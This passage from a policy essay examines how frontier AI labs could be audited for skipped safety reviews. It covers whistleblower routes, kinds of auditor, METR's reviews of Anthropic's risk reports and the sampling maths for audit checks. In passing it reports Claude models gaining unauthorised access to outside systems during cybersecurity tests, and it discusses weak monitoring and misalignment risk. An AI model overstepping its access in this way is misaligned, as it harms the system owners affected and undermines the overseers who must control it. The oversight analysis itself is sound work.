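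The recipient should also have to record a decision, with reasons, by a fixed date. The monthly updates under SB 53 and the three-month limit in Europe are useful minimums, but a model can do a great deal in a month. A few days should be enough here, because the engineer is only asking whether a review took place. If the lab keeps the protected approval records described earlier, the recipient can look up the model and see whether an approval or a recorded exception exists. This would make the report depend less on the engineer's word, and it would clear the colleague quickly if the engineer was mistaken. If a routine check of the same records could have found the mismatch, the colleague would also have less reason to assume that someone had reported it.

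Board members need access too, because executives may be the ones who decided to ignore a warning. OpenAI's director Tasha McCauley learned of Microsoft's India test only because an employee took her aside after a meeting. California's quarterly summaries improve on that, but they appear to cover only reports made through the formal channel, so they might omit emails sent straight to executives, like those from the two OpenAI employees. Directors should be able to read the original reports, and staff should be able to send urgent ones directly to the board's safety committee. The committee would need to reserve that route for serious cases, or it would soon be handling ordinary disagreements about test results.

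Some evidence from other fields supports formal reporting channels. Organisations with hotlines are more likely to learn of fraud from a tip, though this doesn't show whether they act on the tips. Koivula and Koch report that the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in financial sanctions since 2010, so tips to a regulator with strong powers can have large effects. But the commission rewards whistleblowers financially, and the AI Office doesn't.

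Nobody seems to have tested whether an independent recipient, a deadline or access to the board leads AI labs to stop more unreviewed work. California's requirements are less than a year old, and the summaries they produce go to the companies' own officers and directors. Without identifying anyone, a lab could publish how many reports of skipped reviews it received, how long each decision took and how often it paused the work. A low number of reports could mean that staff rarely skip reviews or that their colleagues are afraid to report them. Many reports that never led to a pause would be a clearer warning sign.

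## Who should audit a lab's review, and how much checking is enough?

A lab's own audit team is best placed to do most of the checking, but someone the lab can't dismiss should repeat part of it. If 1% of projects break the review rules, carefully checking about 300 projects gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, provided the auditor picks them at random from records of what the lab's computers did. A sample taken from the reviewers' files would miss every project that was never submitted for review.

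### Four kinds of auditor

Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks how well managers control risks and reports to the board. Schuett (2023) proposed the same for AI labs in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Usually, the teams doing the work handle its everyday risks, specialist risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal audit checks both. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and an internal auditor could check whether the group had seen every model it should have.

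Internal auditors can have the best access, because they can read approvals and computing logs without taking secrets out of the company, but they are less independent. Schuett warns that senior management can capture an audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether individual auditors recognise bad practices. An auditor whose pay depends on the chief executive is unlikely to question an exception the chief executive granted, so the board should appoint the head of audit and set their pay. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also considers who should staff the team. Contractors may be more independent than employees, but hiring them means trusting more people with the company's secrets.

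An outside firm or institute doesn't answer to the chief executive, though the lab may pay it. Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), discuss reviews that cover only whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is strict enough.

That narrow question is useful for finding bypasses, but the answer depends on what the framework covers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic for writing a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a reviewer who checked only that document could report full compliance even if staff had used a model without any review. Reviewers should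 therefore check a lab's internal policies too.

Outside reviewers also depend on what the lab shows them. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, relying heavily on Anthropic for scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR had ten business days to run its own tests, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for more rigorous outside assessment of labs' safety and security practices. Some of them work at METR and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they may end up doing these assessments themselves.

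A newer idea is to put evaluators inside the lab. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for this in September and committed Anthropic to it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators were working there by mid-October and that the company could not veto their findings. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its use and speak directly to employees. An engineer who noticed a skipped review could tell an evaluator in person.

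Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Nolan described the evaluators' access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), but it rests on a voluntary commitment.

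Government officials could have powers that a lab can't withdraw. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that, with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. It was commenting on a proposal to require a federal agency to evaluate models before release. Under that proposal, the agency could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would add little.

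| | Access | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Potentially everything | Works for the company but can report to the board | Senior managers may control it |
| Outside firm or institute | Mostly what the lab supplies | Separate organisation, though the lab may pay it | May not learn what is missing |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Close to an employee's | Separate employer, but daily contact with staff | The lab can end the arrangement |
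| Officials inside the lab | Whatever the law grants | Strongest, if the law gives them real powers | Too few people with the right skills |

The law so far requires little auditing of a lab's review. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes regular independent evaluation as going further than the California and New York laws, which hold large developers to their published frameworks. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, internal audit could help a company meet its responsibilities under the EU's code of practice, but that is weaker than a duty to have an audit team. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering both auditing and embedded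 evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but the proposal is only an early outline.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* on its models. It rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

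In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview staff. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

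Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The private version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples missing from the public report. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of a weakness can help someone exploit it. It did disclose some failures publicly, including an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, as ai.rud.is noted.

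METR's October review didn't test whether anyone had bypassed Anthropic's internal review. METR examined a section describing how Anthropic reviews a model before staff use it, but a description can't show whether someone skipped the process. To check that, METR would have needed a list of models and computing jobs to compare with the approvals.

METR had much better access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

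But the public could see little of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The agreement let METR reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, although readers still can't check the conclusions for themselves.

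The private material mattered here too. Anthropic's public report said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, but in the confidential text Anthropic conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

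Outside criticism seems to have some effect. METR (2026) found in a review published in May that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to publish in a new version of the report.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that a share *p* of a lab's projects breach the review rules, and that an auditor who examines one of them recognises the breach with probability *s*. One random check then finds a breach with probability *ps* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. If the checks are independent, the chance that *n* of them all find nothing is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

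1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − *ps*)^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *ps*). When *ps* is small, the minimum *n* is roughly 3/*ps*.

| Share of projects in breach | Checks needed if the auditor recognises every breach | Checks needed if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

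An auditor who checks 59 projects and finds no breaches can't conclude that nobody broke the rules. That result would be unlikely if 5% of projects were in breach, so the true rate is probably lower. But at a lab with 1,000 projects, even a 3% rate would mean 30 projects in breach.

An audit can also find one breach and miss most of the others. If ten of those 1,000 projects are in breach, an auditor who checks 299 at random will catch about three on average. That may be enough to show that the review process has a problem, and someone thinking of evading review would face roughly a 30% chance of a check. The auditor would have to check nearly all the projects to catch nearly all the evaders.

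The formula assumes the lab has far more projects than the auditor checks. Smaller labs need fewer checks than the formula gives. If a lab has 300 projects and three are in breach, 189 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, as long as the auditor never picks the same project twice.

A more serious problem is that an auditor's mistakes may not be independent. An auditor who always spots a missing approval but never notices when a team leaves out bad test results won't find those omissions by doing more checks, so the lab would need an auditor with different skills. The lab could estimate *s* by planting a few invented breaches of each type in the sample and counting how many the auditor catches.

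These numbers are also relevant to Gyges' complaint about staffing. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amount to about 137 working days. If one check took a day, a team of that size could make 137 checks if it did nothing else. It would then have a 95% chance of finding a breach only if at least 2.2% of projects were in breach.

Software can compare every computing job with the approval it cites, so a lab doesn't have to rely on a sample of jobs to find missing approvals. Auditors can spend their time on what software assesses poorly, such as whether a team described its project honestly.

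### Choosing the right list

The value of *p* depends on the list the auditor samples from. The reviewers' files contain only submitted projects, so *p* is zero for unsubmitted ones, and an auditor who samples from those files will never find one, however many checks they make. Most of the medical audits described earlier had this weakness.

An auditor looking for unreviewed work should start with records of computing jobs, access to model weights and payments for rented computers. The auditor then picks a job at random and asks which approval covered it. The records should come directly from the people who run the machines, because a project's managers could leave something off their own list.

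In the summer of 2026, Anthropic missed an incident because its list of transcripts was incomplete. It was looking for misbehaving models, not for staff who had evaded review. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

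Preparing material for METR, an outsider, revealed the fourth case, although METR itself did not find it. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed this case.

### Checking risky projects more often

A purely random sample is as likely to include a ten-minute experiment as a month-long training run. Suppose a lab's computing records list 1,000 projects, of which 100 are large, meaning they use its most capable models or a great deal of computing. Two of the large projects lack a valid approval, as do 18 of the 900 small ones. The auditor has time to check 120 projects and recognises every breach among those checked.

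| | 120 projects at random | 80 large and 40 small projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching at least one of the two large breaches | 23% | 96% |
| Chance of catching at least one of the 18 small breaches | 90% | 56% |

The weighted sample is usually better for a lab, since an unreviewed training run could do far more damage than an unreviewed small test. The auditor can get a similar effect simply by picking random chip-hours instead of random projects, so that a project that used a hundred times as much computing is a hundred times as likely to come up on each draw. The auditor can also give extra weight to projects that claimed an exception or ran with safeguards off.

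Small projects still need some checks, because people could otherwise avoid scrutiny by splitting up a large project. The auditor's idea of what is risky may also be wrong, as the Seoul hospital's audits suggested.

Weighting complicates the estimate of the overall breach rate. In the example, each small project the auditor checks represents 22.5 projects, while each large one represents 1.25. Dividing the breaches found by 120 could therefore give a badly misleading rate.

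### Secrets, money and unsettled science

Labs can reasonably object that auditors would see information useful to rivals or attackers. Auditors can reduce this risk by working inside the lab, where they can read sensitive records without taking copies away. The lab can also limit how many outsiders need access. Its internal team could make the 299 checks, and an outsider could then repeat 30 of them, choosing which ones only after the team had recorded its findings. If the outsider found breaches the team had missed, the board would know it couldn't rely on the team's other results.

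Much of what the public needs to know about bypasses isn't very sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But a rival would learn almost nothing from how many projects an auditor checked, how many lacked approval and whether the lab stopped them.

Payment is harder to deal with. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator hoping to renew a contract that large has a reason to be lenient. Unpaid evaluators avoid this conflict, but they still need the lab's permission to continue.

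Labs could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose each lab's auditor and change it every few years. A new auditor has less reason to protect old mistakes. Someone who stands to lose from a false answer could also pay for the audit, as US Oncology did for Werner Bezwoda's breast cancer trial.

Some critics think it is too early for audits. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of AI evaluation and the evaluators' independence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so companies should publish their evidence instead of asking the public to trust an auditor's opaque judgement.

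This is a strong objection to letting an auditor certify that a model is safe. It is much weaker against audits that look for bypasses, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of AI risk to check whether a training run that began on 3 June had been approved by then.
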